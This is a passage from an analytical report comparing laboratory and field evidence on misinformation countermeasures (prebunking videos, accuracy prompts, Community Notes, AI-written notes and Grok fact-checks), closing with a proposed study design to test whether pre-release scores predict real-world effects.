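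Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues also compared different periods before and after the campaign began. They found significant effects, sometimes in opposite directions, depending on the period, and attributed them to noise. A builder should choose the period before looking at the data, based on how long the effect is likely to last.

One field trial, however, found an effect close to those in the laboratory and far larger than any found on YouTube. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* describes a 19-second video that reached 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. In a later poll, 59.6% of the treatment group recognised that a headline was emotionally manipulative, compared with 38.2% of the control group. The gap was still about 22 points five months later.

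But the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those it reached, and fewer than 1% of them answered the poll. People who kept watching may already have been better at spotting manipulation. If the video did nothing for everyone else, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 0.12 × 21.4 = 2.6 points. The poll had a single headline and two possible answers, so a viewer who had simply learned to answer "manipulative" would also have got it right.

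### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about whether something is true before they share it. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combined 20 survey experiments with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10%. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, which appears to summarise the same experiments, reports that sharing discernment rose by 72%.

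Both figures can be right. Suppose people would share 34% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. If a prompt lowers the rate for false headlines to 27%, people share 10% fewer of them, but the gap between true and false grows from 4 points to 7, a rise of 75%. Someone who expected a 72% improvement on a real platform would be disappointed, even if the survey had predicted the change in false posts exactly.

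*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) tested the prompts as advertisements. Meta ran one experiment on 33 million Facebook users. People who had shared misinformation in the previous week were 2.6% less likely to share any in the hour after seeing a prompt. There was no detectable effect over the full three weeks, in which people saw about three prompts. An academic team ran a trial on Twitter with 75,763 users and showed the treatment group about three prompts a day for at least eight days. Active users who had shared misinformation before became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share links to low-quality sites.

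The surveys correctly predicted the direction of the effect but overstated its size, by a factor of about four on Facebook and about two on Twitter. These comparisons are loose, because the surveys measured intentions and the field trials measured behaviour. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues give a plausible reason for the smaller effects in the field, which is that prompts work only when people can tell that something is probably false, and real misinformation may be more believable than the headlines researchers choose. People also scroll past advertisements, which usually have small effects. In more than 600 Facebook advertising experiments by large companies, the median increase in purchases and similar outcomes was 5%.

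The Facebook experiment is especially useful because it measured changes in both misinformation and other posts. Among people who had recently shared misinformation, the number of misinformation posts fell by about 2.9% in the hour after a prompt. Other posts fell by about 0.6%, which could be chance, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.023). The prompts therefore seem to have discouraged false posts in particular. Most field trials of this kind can't show that because they count only false or manipulative material.

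### Labels and Community Notes

Laboratory results came closer to effects in real use for fact-checking labels. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Warning labels reduced sharing of the false ones by about 25%. When X tested Community Notes, users who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. The close match may be partly luck, because the labels came from professionals and the notes from volunteers.

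The effect on a whole post is harder to predict. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in 2023. For each of the 6,757 posts that received a note, they built a comparison from posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never got one themselves. Reposts after the note appeared were 46.1% lower than expected from the comparison. This is a larger drop than X's test found, perhaps because each person who decides not to repost also keeps the post from others who might have reposted it.

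Over a post's whole life, however, notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%. That is about a quarter of 46.1%, so about a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come when the note arrived. Only 16.9% of the posts in the study got a note. If those posts were about as popular as the others, notes reduced total reposts by about 2% (0.169 × 11.6%).

Testing notes on readers before release could have predicted the 25% to 34% figure fairly well, but not the 2% figure, which depends on how quickly notes appear and how many posts get one. According to *Needs More Ratings*, 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. A builder with a good note-writing tool may therefore help true claims more by making the tool faster than by making its notes more convincing.

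### AI-written notes

AI can work at that speed, and since September 2025 X has allowed outside programs to propose notes. Li and Bakker ran one such program for three months (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). It used one model to research each post and another to write a note, then discarded notes that failed a quality check. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote about the same set of posts.

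| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful enough to appear publicly | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated unhelpful by the system | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Helpfulness score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

People wrote better notes by the measure in the first row. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings. The scoring system marks down notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI did slightly but significantly better. Laboratory studies had also found AI notes about as good as human ones or better. Whether the results from X confirm those studies depends on which row is used. The last row is a fairer test of the writing, but the first is closer to what readers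 of X experienced.

The field trial also revealed a fault that a set of matched claims would probably miss. People who criticised the AI's notes were more likely to say that no note was needed than people who criticised human notes (36.6% compared with 25.7%), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. A tool can't make that mistake on a test set made entirely of factual claims.

X uses staged release for AI writers in Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says that a new AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes. Nearly all must have working links and contain no abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number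 rated unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes that have a reasonable number of ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

The initial test rejected few writers. Of 65 accounts that started, 13 never submitted 50 notes, 5 failed the helpfulness check, 15 passed but never published, and 32 published. Most selection happens afterwards, through ratings. By June 2026, the largest AI writer, run by the company behind X, was producing 52% of all notes rated helpful while using 22% of the raters' effort.

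That is an impressive result, but the outcome measured was helpfulness, and the company trained this writer on what raters had previously found helpful. Forethought warns about this kind of training. The danger is smaller here because notes must cite sources and need support from people who usually disagree. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study appeared in 2024, before AI wrote notes, so someone should repeat it on AI notes and on less settled subjects.

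A new tool can also change how people use older ones. The news site Indicator reports a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who found that in the three months after X introduced its chatbot, Grok, people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes than expected from the earlier trend. Grok may not have caused the decline. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and the number of helpful notes has risen by 86% since AI began writing them. Both findings could be true, and testing a single tool before release could not have predicted either.

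### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Users of X can also tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. In the sample of 100 posts in *@Grok Is This True?*, the public bot agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers access directly did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers wasn't significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. A builder who tested the underlying model and then released a faster or differently instructed version could therefore overestimate its accuracy. The samples are small, though. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites 188 posts on which one version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

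Average agreement also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Glauser reports that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. They did especially poorly on breaking news, because they had little reliable material to draw on. Newer models probably do better than these 2025 ones, but a test on last year's claims would still leave out the most difficult hours of a news story.

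Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Trials often hide a tool's name to keep the comparison fair, so a builder should also run a version that shows the name, since people will see it in real use.

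Even a helpful answer may have little effect on what most people believe. *Fact-check?* analyzed 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that Grok's answers often reached few people. Some of the people who ask aren't in doubt, and tag the bot to mock whoever wrote the post.

### A study that would settle the matter

No study was found that scored several reasoning tools for balance before release and then compared the scores with what happened in use. Miller and colleagues come closest. X has a quality score and later ratings for each AI writer that published, but their paper doesn't report whether the scores predict the ratings, and it combines all the outside writers into one group. They plan to compare writing methods directly, but that comparison would still judge notes by their ratings, and writers that failed the entry test would have no field results.

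A better study might take 20 tools with the same purpose, such as fact-checkers for readers, and include some that look weak. Researchers would give each tool four scores before release:

- its balance on matched claims
- its effect on users' discernment
- its balance after deceivers have practised against it
- its predicted balance after adaptation

Researchers would then offer each tool to a random group of people for six months, while one more group would get no tool. Every month, everyone would judge a new set of recently circulated claims and a few forecasts. Independent checkers would later determine the correct answers. The field outcome would be the balance for everyone offered the tool, including people who never opened it.

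The researchers would rank the tools by each score and by the field outcome, and calculate the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of tools and d is the difference between a tool's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five tools rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before release and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in use. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five tools are too few to make this convincing, because 8 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least this high, so it would happen by chance about 7% of the time. With 20 tools, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. That would be enough to show that a test has some value, but not that it beats another test with a correlation of 0.4.

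Each group must be large enough to rank the tools reliably. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for the tools' true effects in use and 25 points for individual people's gaps between true and false claims. With 625 people per tool, each average has a standard error of 25/√625 = 1 point, so real differences make up 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the variance between tools. If the scores before release are equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.75 will appear as about 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The study would need 12,500 people for the tools and several hundred more for comparison, which would make it much smaller than the Facebook experiment.

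Until someone runs it, the evidence for each test is partial.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | Evidence that it predicts effects in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched true and false claims | How much more the tool helps true claims when the answers are known | Open questions, jokes and opinions, late arrival, and whether anyone uses the tool | Weak and indirect. AI notes did well in offline studies and with raters on X, but the public version of Grok seemed less accurate than versions tested directly |
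| Users' discernment | Whether people tell true from false better with the tool, apart from general suspicion | People who ignore the tool, effects that fade, and reactions to its name | The best of the four, though mostly from videos, prompts and labels. The direction usually held, but effects were often two to ten times smaller in use |
| Motivated deceivers | How well the tool withstands people paid to beat it | Methods nobody tried, and attackers with more time or money | None found that compares such tests with later attacks. The work on Community Notes simulated attacks on real data |
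| Models of adaptation | Which methods deceivers would choose once they know about the tool, and the balance that would follow | Unforeseen methods, habit, and mistakes in the assumed numbers | None found for reasoning tools. The spam classifier of Hardt and colleagues faced responses that came from a formula |
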